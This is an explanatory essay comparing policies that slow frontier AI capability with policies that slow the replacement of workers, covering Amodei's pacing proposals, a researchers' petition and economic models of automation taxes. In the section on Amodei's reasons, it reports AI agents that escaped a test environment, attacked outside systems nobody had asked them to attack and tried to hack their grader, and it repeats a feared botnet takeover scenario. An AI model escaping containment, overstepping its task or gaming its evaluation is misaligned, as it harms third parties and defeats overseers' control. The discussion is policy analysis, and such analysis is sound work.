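# Slowing AI capability or slowing job replacement: what people want and what is likely to be adopted

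## Two kinds of AI restraint

Governments, companies and unions can restrain artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. Technical pacing means deliberately slowing improvement in the most capable AI models, for example by capping the computing power a company may use for its next model. Labour-displacement pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI replaces paid workers, whatever the models can do. For example, a union contract might forbid a studio from replacing its voice actors with software, and the contract would work the same way even if AI never improved again.

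Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them. Displacement is the loss of all or a large part of a paid job because a machine now does the work.

People often conflate the two kinds of restraint in public debate. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) backs a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on common capability limits and stay below them until they can better understand and monitor their systems. To show that the public is worried, Fauchet cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 71% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. But a capability limit would not stop employers from replacing staff with models already on sale.

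Some people want AI development to slow down and workplace adoption to speed up, or the reverse. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, observed that the case for slowing AI had gained force after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, but also complained that companies adopt AI far too slowly. An opinion piece in China Daily (2026) proposed the opposite, advancing AI development while limiting abrupt job displacement. In June 2026, Anthropic released separate frameworks for regulating frontier AI and for dealing with job losses, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

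### From chips to lost jobs

A job lost to AI is the last step in a long chain. Chip makers and data-centre builders supply computing power, or "compute". A developer uses it for research experiments and for training, the process that fits a model's internal numbers to large amounts of data. The developer may keep the finished model for its own use or release it, either as a paid service or as open weights, which are files that anyone can download and run. Firms that adopt the model buy access, connect it to their data and rearrange work around it. Some tasks then no longer need a person. A job disappears only if those tasks made up enough of somebody's work and the employer cuts the post instead of filling it with other duties.

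Technical pacing acts on the early links. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are created in a given jurisdiction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses the phrase to mean slowing improvement without halting training. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this "capability restraint" and distinguishes it from safety research and risk evaluation. Labour-displacement pacing acts from adoption onwards.

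"AI as Normal Technology", an influential essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes methods (what a model can do) from applications (products built on it), and both of these from adoption. Adoption has two parts. Individual users first learn what the product is good for, and organisations and laws adapt more slowly. The slides of a talk by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage. A large language model is a method, an AI code editor is an application, individuals who make simple apps with it are early adopters, and "extreme personalization" is what adaptation might eventually bring.

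*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Deployment means putting an existing model to use in products, firms or public services. The paper also distinguishes deployment from diffusion, because a company can release a feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight and find that hardly anyone uses it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Usage has grown a great deal since then, so the figure is better evidence for this distinction than for the current speed of adoption.

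Researchers disagree about how closely AI capability, adoption and job replacement are linked. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the progress of capabilities, the pace of diffusion and the ability of AI to substitute for labour as separate unknowns. Tawil reports that the people most alarmed about jobs expect adoption to follow capability with little friction. If they are right, slowing AI capability would also delay much of the displacement. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it would do little for workers in the near term, because organisations have yet to absorb the models they already have.

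### What each instrument reaches

felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* sorts possible measures by target (computing infrastructure, research and development, training, deployment) and by method (caps, taxes, regulation). The table below places the main measures on the longer chain.

| Instrument | Where it acts | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
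| Compute limit | Chips, research and training | Use of existing models |
| Training pause | Training of new models | Adoption of finished models; cheaper ways of running them |
| Pre-release approval | Release | The developer's own use of an unreleased model; models already on sale |
| Automation tax: a charge on AI use or on replacing workers | Adoption | Capability; replacement that still pays after tax |
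| Automation ban: a rule against using AI to replace workers in a named occupation or industry | Adoption | Capability; all other occupations |
| Staffing mandate: a rule that a human must be present or must perform a task, even if a machine could do it | Tasks | Capability; staff above the required minimum |
| Layoff rule: required notice, consultation or severance pay | Jobs lost | Capability; posts that firms leave empty |

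Final training runs use only about a tenth of a developer's research and development compute, according to an estimate felipecalerof cites from one laboratory in one year. A cap on training runs alone would therefore let most experiments continue, so felipecalerof recommends capping total research compute, with a progressive tax just below the cap and a limit on single training runs as a backstop.

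A training pause can speed up deployment. In the simplest version that AI Futures Project describes, the government requires companies to spend all their compute on inference (running finished models) for outside customers. A milder version reserves 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the companies must publish. Both versions let developers keep earning revenue and shift compute from building models to selling them. Another proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training about nine months earlier. Customers could then have a model before its developer uses it to help develop the next one, which is close to the reverse of pre-release approval.

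A flat tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes and that developers bill for, would fall as heavily on uses that assist workers as on uses that replace them. felipecalerof prefers a tax that rises with the model's capability, on the assumption that stronger models replace more people. In the post, felipecalerof concedes that this assumption may be false, that no simple measure of capability exists, and that firms facing a high tax could switch to open-weight models on their own machines.

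Layoff rules come last in the chain and apply only when someone is dismissed, so severance pay doesn't help a graduate who was never hired. Tawil points out that law firms and consultancies might simply hire fewer juniors. He cites a November 2025 preprint by Stanford researchers that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, though other researchers dispute that AI has affected the labour market much so far.

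Slowing job replacement also requires restraint from more parties than slowing capability does, because only a few developers build frontier models but any employer can automate. *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (Dunham, 2026) reports a workplace expert's view that companies face their own prisoner's dilemma over deployment, in which each gains by going ahead whatever its rivals do, even if all would prefer that everyone waited.

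### A worked example

A simple formula separates the quantities on which these instruments act:

**jobs displaced per year = jobs AI could do × yearly adoption rate × share of uses that replace rather than assist**

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose existing models could do 20 million jobs, and firms bring AI into 5% of those jobs each year, replacing the worker in 20% of cases and assisting the worker in the rest. AI then reaches 1 million jobs a year, assisting 800,000 workers and displacing 200,000.

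If capability is frozen, the first term stays at 20 million, the other two do not change, and displacement continues at 200,000 a year for as long as firms still have jobs on that list to reach. The freeze prevents the increase that better models would have caused. If they had raised the first term to 30 million, for example, displacement would have risen to 300,000 a year. But displacement can grow even when progress has stopped completely. If developers use their idle training compute to serve customers, and cheaper access raises adoption from 5% to 6%, displacement rises to 240,000 a year.

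Halving the replacement share to 10% instead, for instance through staffing mandates, would reduce displacement to 100,000 while models keep improving. But once AI could do 40 million jobs, the same adoption rate and 10% replacement share would bring displacement back to 200,000. Labour-displacement pacing therefore has to tighten over time to keep the number of lost jobs constant as capability grows.

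The three terms are hard to measure and affect one another, since better models may also raise adoption and tilt use towards replacement. Two tests that Tawil describes give very different pictures of the first term, "jobs AI could do". On GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, expert judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as equal to or better than those of professionals 83% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects that take a person several days, the best system that month matched the human standard in 4.17% of cases. Newer models have since replaced both systems, but anyone estimating the first term still has to decide which kind of test resembles a job. The formula also leaves out the new jobs that cheaper services and new businesses may create, which optimists expect to outnumber the old ones.

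Some measures affect more than one term. A halt to data-centre building limits the compute for both training models and serving customers, so it slows both capability growth and adoption. felipecalerof considers this a drawback of such moratoria, because they would hold back modest, useful systems and specialised scientific ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, along with frontier models. In the invented example, a halt that kept the first term at 20 million and cut adoption to 4% would reduce displacement to 160,000. Pre-release approval also slows both capability growth and adoption, though more weakly, since firms cannot adopt a model that the regulator holds back. A tax on deployment also affects capability, because it reduces developers' revenue and therefore the money for the next model.

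### Limits for safety, limits for jobs, and compensation

Limits on AI deployment can be unrelated to employment. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) use the breach to argue, in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, that competition pushes AI into use faster than people can control it. They call for safeguards that keep humans in control, but a system that met those safeguards could still replace a whole department.

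Safety limits on AI differ from economic ones in what would justify lifting them. A safety limit is no longer needed once the system proves reliable, but a limit imposed for economic reasons matters most then, because employers want to buy machines that do the job well. Staffing mandates cannot be classified by their wording alone. People may support a rule that a human must sit in the cab of a self-driving lorry for safety reasons, for economic reasons, or as a coalition whose members have different reasons.

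Many older rules also slow adoption as a side effect. Narayanan and Kapoor mention malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as guardrails on doctors' use of AI, and Tawil adds the licensing regimes that restrict which tasks AI may legally perform in medicine, law and finance. The stated purpose of these rules is to protect patients and clients, but they also lower the adoption rate in the formula.

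Compensation does not change any term in the formula. It covers income support, insurance, retraining and new jobs for displaced workers, without slowing the technology. Wage insurance, which Tawil wants researchers to pilot, pays cash to displaced workers who find a new job at a lower wage. In a hypothetical scheme that covers half the gap, someone who falls from $60,000 a year to $45,000 would receive $7,500 a year but would not get the original job back. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) likewise lists "brakes" and "buffers" as separate groups of policy for workers, next to "steers" and "shifts".

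An automation tax is a form of restraint only if it leads firms to keep their staff. If firms pay the tax and automate anyway, it still gives the government money for compensation, possibly just as its revenue from taxes on wages declines.

### How surveys ask about restraint

Survey questions about these policies come in two main formats. A support-or-oppose question asks about one policy at a time. Respondents don't have to give anything up to approve, so the same person can support a training pause, an automation ban and free retraining, and some people tend to agree with whatever they hear. A forced choice makes people pick between two policies. It shows which one they would put first, but not whether they want both or neither, and the result depends heavily on the alternative offered. People may prefer an automation ban to doing nothing, but prefer retraining to the ban. Results also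 depend on how respondents are recruited. A probability-based panel recruits its members at random from the population, for example by writing to randomly drawn addresses, and a sample of 1,000 has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, or somewhat more after weighting. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers. Pollsters weight them to match the population in age, sex and education, but cannot correct for traits they do not measure, such as an unusual familiarity with AI among people who answer online surveys for small payments. Opt-in panels are cheaper and can still work well for survey experiments, in which random groups get different information or wording, because the comparison is between groups of the same volunteers.

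Neither format measures salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Some survey questions cited in arguments about restraint are also not about policy. The 71% in Pew's survey were making a forecast about jobs, and they may want AI slowed, compensation, or no government action.

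## The case for slowing frontier capability

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the most detailed recent case for technical pacing. He asks AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, though he expects progress to still feel fast. Companies would use the extra time to align the models, which means getting them to pursue the goals their developers intend, and to let outside evaluators check the results.

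Eight months earlier, he had rejected the idea. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He also argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to make them stop. In Semafor's summary at the time, he advised democracies to move fast to outpace autocracies, but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

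By June, Amodei wanted stronger regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), a summary, reports that he proposed mandatory outside testing of frontier models and a government power to block unsafe releases. A regulator with that power could hold back a dangerous model but would not set the pace of the industry as a whole.

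### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei gives two reasons for going further in September. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. He thinks this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems if nobody restrains it.

The other reason is the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the agents tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Amodei concedes that the damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds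 of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The break-in shows that agents can behave this way. Amodei presents his forecast of 6 to 12 months as a worry and does not derive it from a calculation. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that capability is growing faster than the ability to control it, and people at rival companies share that view. Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

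Competition is one reason safety work falls behind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. A company that does this work moves more slowly than a rival that skips it. Automated research adds to the problem because it leaves people less time between model generations to find out how a model fails. OpenAI believes AI systems may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*.

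### The researchers' petition

Employees of the leading companies had made a related request on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They want the option to buy time but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They say they turned to a government because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios described the same problem in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

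An early version of the page listed 1,171 signatories, and Willison, a software developer and blogger, later counted 1,324. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording. In a personal comment, John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he would also like laboratories to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

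Some of the disagreement over the petition comes from different forecasts. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observes that opponents who want AI to go "fast" imagine a speed that is extreme by historical standards but much slower than many supporters expect. Someone who expects steady progress has little reason to want to slow automated research.

### Three steps and who endorsed them

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside body, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The rest of the plan depends on them, since no company will slow down because of a rival's promise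 that it cannot check.

He then wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would need government support, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps need not happen in this order.

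Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman agreed within hours that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right"; Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already proposed a standards body for the industry, and he agreed as well, according to Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Only Altman's endorsement came with a concrete commitment.

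Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). On the day of the petition, which Meta's chief AI scientist had signed, Zuckerberg argued in the Wall Street Journal that the defining question about superintelligence is who gets to use it.

### Why this case can leave the workplace alone

Amodei names serious economic disruption as one of AI's main risks, alongside loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Yet no step in his plan limits what employers may do with AI. His proposals for workers, made in June, were better measurement of job losses, wage insurance, tax credits for companies that retain staff, and long-term income support. Most of these are compensation, but the retention credit is a mild form of labour-displacement pacing because it pays employers to delay replacing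 people. He has since said that employment risks may constrain the speed of US deployment (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*, 2026).

People who hold this view can treat catastrophic risk and job loss as separate problems because they think the catastrophic risk comes from new capabilities. A single dangerous system inside a laboratory is enough to cause a catastrophe, however few customers it has. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test, so restricting how law firms or insurers use AI would not have prevented it. felipecalerof argues that misalignment and catastrophic misuse come mostly from more capable models, whereas job loss depends on how intensively firms deploy AI. A limit should therefore apply to the part of the industry that causes the harm. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's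 safety standards woefully inadequate for what is coming, but accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects.

Existing models also offer most of the near-term benefits, because most organisations have barely begun to use them. felipecalerof adds that the spread of weaker systems gives institutions a chance to adapt before stronger ones arrive. This argument is stronger for office software than for medicine. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If such cures need better models, a slowdown will delay some of them, and people will die in the meantime. Supporters of pacing have to argue that the reduction in risk outweighs this harm.

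Current labour data make it easier to treat job replacement as the lower priority. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. The headline refers to Amodei's warnings of a "white-collar bloodbath". McCrory's finding describes the effect of AI so far and is weak evidence about the effect of models that can do most office work.

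### Slowing only in critical windows

When thousands of people called for a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei thought the idea made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying alignment on them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can do both, so researchers can study them to learn how training goes wrong. He estimates that spending even an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

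felipecalerof turns this intuition into a theory of timing. A critical window is a range of capability in which preparation achieves the most, just before the models become dangerous. For alignment, it is the period when researchers can study systems close to the ones they fear. For unemployment, it might be the time when displacement has just begun and governments are most willing to act. The purpose of a slowdown is to lengthen the time spent inside the window, and a badly timed pause can shorten it.

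Suppose, for example, that AI capability stands at 40 on some scale and grows by 10 points a year, and that the critical window runs from 50 to 60.

| Policy | Window opens after | Window closes after | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Six-month pause now, then normal growth | 18 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| Six-month pause now, then 12 points a year | 16 months | 26 months | 10 months |
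| Half speed inside the window | 12 months | 36 months | 24 months |

Capability grows faster after a pause because of what felipecalerof calls an overhang. During a pause on training, engineers still design better chips and researchers still find more efficient methods. When the pause ends, developers can use these improvements at once, and capability partly catches up. In the example, the pause postpones the danger by two months but takes away two months of the most useful preparation time.

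Nobody knows in advance where a window begins, so felipecalerof prefers adjustable limits, such as a compute cap that rises slowly and that a regulator can tighten as evidence arrives. But the longer a limit holds, the cheaper it becomes to exceed, so more companies and countries can break it, and each has more to gain by doing so. More time inside the window also gives thieves longer to steal a powerful model. felipecalerof accepts that a full pause could be right if the harm arrives suddenly, without warning signs, or if preparation takes so long that slow progress would leave too little time.

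The proposed limits would gain much less time than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, repeats that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, even though the rule does not concern employment.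 Lifland stresses that both figures are very uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If they are roughly right, the regulator would have to make the waiting period several times longer to gain a year.

### Would China keep going?

In January, Amodei treated authoritarian rivals as a reason not to slow down, but by September he treated them as a limit on how much to slow down. In a passage discussed in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more than that, he fears, less careful developers would take the risks that US companies are trying to avoid, and China might dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

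The American lead over China can change. After the September essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would slow Chinese developers and give American ones more time to work on safety. In his November essay, by Mowshowitz's account, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. felipecalerof adds that politics may shift enough to allow an international agreement, so governments should work out in advance how they would slow down.

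Lifland thinks this leaves far too little time. In his view, making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they must to avoid losing.

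Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, doubts that anyone can measure the lead the plan relies on. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots, factories or working applications, and leading on a benchmark does not give a country the capacity to build drones. He also warns that a large American lead could provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. If Chinese leaders believed that US companies were close to a decisive advantage, they might act first by moving against Taiwan or disrupting American AI projects.

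The China objection is strongest against a long halt by one country alone, which neither Amodei nor Lifland proposes as a lasting policy. It is weaker against a slowdown shorter than the American lead. If alignment needs only one more year of work, the United States may be able to slow down for that long without China's consent, but if it needs a decade, only an international agreement would be enough.

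### Who gains from a slower frontier?

Several critics see the proposal as a way to protect the leading companies. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing to stop open source and concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, an opinion column for Semafor, Albergotti (2026) suggests that a costly race to build the biggest models may be a poor sales pitch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but finds that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Testing rules, for instance, would require competitors to adopt practices Anthropic already follows. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

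Anthropic had already said in the summer that it has never advocated banning open-weight models, though it did want a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, answers the broader charge by pointing to the petition. He considers it a disservice to explain the fears of more than 1,300 researchers as an attempt to shut out competitors. The signatories work for rival companies, so they can hardly all be serving Anthropic, but established companies as a group could still benefit from rules that keep newcomers out.

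How much pacing favours the leaders depends on the policy. Large companies can absorb the costs of testing and reporting rules more easily than small ones. By contrast, felipecalerof notes that a cap on each company's research compute would restrict only the leaders and let followers catch up, which may be fairer to competitors but leaves more companies close to the dangerous level. A self-interested proposal can still address a real risk. Karpf concludes that governments should set the rules without letting the industry shape them, and someone who wants slower frontier development could accept that.

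### One commitment out of three

Anthropic could carry out only one of the three steps in the September essay on its own, embedding evaluators, and that is all it promised. Evaluators can find and report problems, but their presence does not slow anything down. Common limits required other companies and the US government to act, and global coordination also required foreign governments. Berkowitz found it hard to imagine that companies with so much money at stake would restrain themselves without knowing that their competitors would too.

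Karpf doubts that even the evaluators would be effective under a voluntary arrangement. Bank supervisors have power because the law places them in banks and the government can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who works among Anthropic's staff for a fraction of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud.

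Amodei argues that voluntary action should lead to law. In September he called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and his November outline would also let the government block the training or internal use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic has begun working with evaluators and has promised further steps, including a trial 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimates that this wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

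## The case for slowing the replacement of workers

The main arguments for limiting how fast employers replace workers come from economists, who developed most of them for industrial robots and office software before ChatGPT existed. They accept that automation makes a country richer in the long run, but argue that employers may automate faster than workers can move to other jobs, and that the harm in the meantime can exceed what employers gain by hurrying.

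### A hundred jobs

Suppose machines can take over 100 jobs, and the labour market can absorb 20 displaced workers a year into equally good jobs. If employers automate all 100 jobs at once, 20 workers find new jobs straight away, and 80 are unemployed in the first year, 60 in the second, 40 in the third and 20 in the fourth, a total of 200 worker-years of unemployment. If employers automate only 20 jobs a year, every displaced worker moves straight into a new job. But people still do 80 of the jobs in the first year, 60 in the second and so on, so employers give up 200 job-years of savings.

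The two totals match because automating a job one year before its worker can move creates one year of unemployment and one year of savings. Pacing therefore raises the total only if a year of unemployment harms a worker more than a year of savings benefits a firm. Going slower than 20 jobs a year reduces savings without preventing any more unemployment. At 10 a year, employers forgo 450 job-years of savings.

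Now suppose each worker earns $50,000 and values the free time in an idle year at $10,000, so that the idle year costs $40,000.

| Case | Cost of an idle year | Yearly saving per machine | Gain from pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine costs $35,000 a year | $40,000 | $15,000 | $5 million |
| Machine costs $5,000 a year | $40,000 | $45,000 | −$1 million |
| Machine costs $5,000 a year, worker has no savings or insurance | $55,000 | $45,000 | $2 million |

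Cheap AI weakens the case for pacing, because employing people for work that a machine does almost for free wastes a lot of money. The case is stronger when workers lack insurance, so the last row adds $15,000 for the harm that follows when someone without savings loses an income, such as losing a home or giving up a training course. Unemployment benefits can prevent much of that harm, but the work is still lost, and taxpayers bear the cost instead of the worker.

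This arithmetic does not show that employers would choose the wrong speed. In the first row, a worker could offer to stay for $34,000 a year. The firm would pay less than the machine costs, and the worker would be much better off than without a job. To justify a tax or a limit, economists need to explain why such bargains fail or why it matters who bears the losses.

### Why automation can be too fast

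Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that firms automate too soon when displaced workers cannot borrow. In their model, a displaced worker's income falls, then partly recovers as the worker slowly moves into another occupation. Unable to borrow against the better years, the worker might gladly give up $1.50 of income five years from now for an extra dollar today, even though a dollar today is worth only $1.20 in five years at the market interest rate. Slower automation would make roughly this trade, by raising the worker's early wages at the expense of later output. But firms plan their investments at the market rate and don't account for the higher value the worker places on early income. Beraja and Zorzi stress that a government should therefore slow automation even if it cares only about efficiency, not equality.

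Lehr and Restrepo's *Optimal Gradualism* (2024) instead bases its case on concern for the workers who lose out. A dollar does more good for someone whose wages have collapsed than for someone whose wages have risen. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only about 2.7% of American workers in disrupted routine jobs, such as clerical and production work, moved to other occupations each year. A tax on the machines props up wages for those still stuck there. The tax should be higher the more the technology lowers wages and the more displaced workers have to cut their spending. As workers leave these occupations, fewer benefit from the tax, and the best rate falls to zero.

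*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models an economy in which people choose a routine or non-routine occupation before they start work and can never switch. The government sees what people earn but not what kind of worker they are. If it supports low earners generously, highly paid workers may cut their hours and claim the support too. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive, so a robot tax narrows the pay gap between them without encouraging this. The tax helps older workers who chose their occupation before the robots came. But young people can still choose, and protecting routine work would weaken their incentive to learn something else. The government therefore has to promise to end the tax and then do so, despite the temptation to extend it.

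Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, also assume that the income tax cannot distinguish between types of worker, but they leave out the transition between jobs. They show that, in competitive markets, the best tax on robots depends on how much robots change wages at each level of the income distribution, and that finding it does not require knowing how robots and people divide tasks. They take these wage effects from a study of robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) news article, reports that the study found each robot added in manufacturing replaced about 3.3 workers.

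### Low taxes, mostly temporary

The four papers use different reasoning but all arrive at single-digit taxes or slightly more.

| Paper | Best tax on automation | How long it lasts | Unnecessary if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | About 5%, rising to 6.5% over a decade | Near zero by year 25 | Displaced workers can borrow freely, move at once or receive targeted transfers |
| Lehr and Restrepo | 7.5–10% in the first decade | Down to 1% after about 35 years in the fastest phase-out | Aid can go specifically to disrupted occupations |
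| Guerreiro and colleagues | 5.1%, 2.2% and 0.6% in successive decades from 2018 | Zero after three decades | Taxes can differ between routine and non-routine workers with equal incomes |
| Costinot and Werning | 1–3.7% | No fixed end, but may fall as robots spread | Taxes can differ between types of worker |

Costinot and Werning's range is the published one, as reported by Dizikes. Their April 2022 draft had a range of 3.78–6.42%. The tax may fall over time because each additional robot affects wages less in an economy that already has many. Werning says people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

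Even a small tax can slow automation considerably in these models. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that with their tax, half the transition would take 22 years instead of 16. Workers in the automated occupations would gain the equivalent of 0.80% more lifetime consumption, while other workers would lose 0.19% and later generations 0.08%. They put the overall gain at 0.20%, but an earlier draft (Beraja and Zorzi 2022) put it at 4%, so the direction of the result is more robust than its size.

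The gains from taxing automation look larger for the workers whom automation harms. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that the automation of routine jobs left affected workers 1–3% worse off, while everybody else gained about 8%. The best tax would have turned that loss into a gain of up to 1% and reduced everybody else's gain by one or two percentage points. Direct payments could have the same effect, but Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the tax they study would cost about $19,000 for each affected worker, or some $1.1 trillion in total. For comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for the programme that helps workers displaced by foreign trade.

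None of this implies that the technology itself should improve more slowly. When Lehr and Restrepo halve the speed at which automation technology advances in their model, with no tax in place, welfare falls by 0.42%. A small tax mainly deters automation that is barely profitable, so society loses little, and the government can distribute the revenue. Slower progress raises no revenue and makes every machine more expensive, including those that save the most. With the best tax in place, faster progress always raises welfare in their model. Costinot and Werning likewise conclude that technological progress is always welcome, even when the government's tax tools are limited.

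In these models, concern for displaced workers is a reason to tax the use of machines, but not to slow their improvement. This supports treating slower job replacement and slower AI progress as separate policies. The models leave out catastrophic risk, so they have no bearing on Amodei's reasons for slowing frontier AI.

### From robots to language models

All four papers base their numbers on several decades in which machines took over routine work. AI differs in ways that both weaken and strengthen the case for slowing replacement. Beraja and Zorzi note that AI for language tends to affect skilled, better-paid people, who can borrow more easily than factory workers or cashiers. That weakens their main reason for a tax. But they also found in further simulations that slowing automation brings larger gains when the wages of affected and unaffected workers diverge faster than they did after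 1980.

Guerreiro and colleagues' argument for a tax depends on which jobs AI replaces. The tax would narrow the pay gap, as it does in their model, if AI replaces clerks and mostly helps lawyers and programmers, but it would protect people near the top of the pay scale if AI replaces the lawyers and programmers. Their advice to end the tax once older workers retire also assumes that young people know which occupations are safe, and few people could confidently say which are safe from AI.

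The rates may also be far too low to matter. Suppose the cost of using AI for a given task halves every year. A 5% tax would then delay when AI undercuts a worker's wage by less than four weeks, and a 10% tax by about seven weeks. To cause a delay of a full year, the tax would have to double the price of AI, and double it again for each further year.

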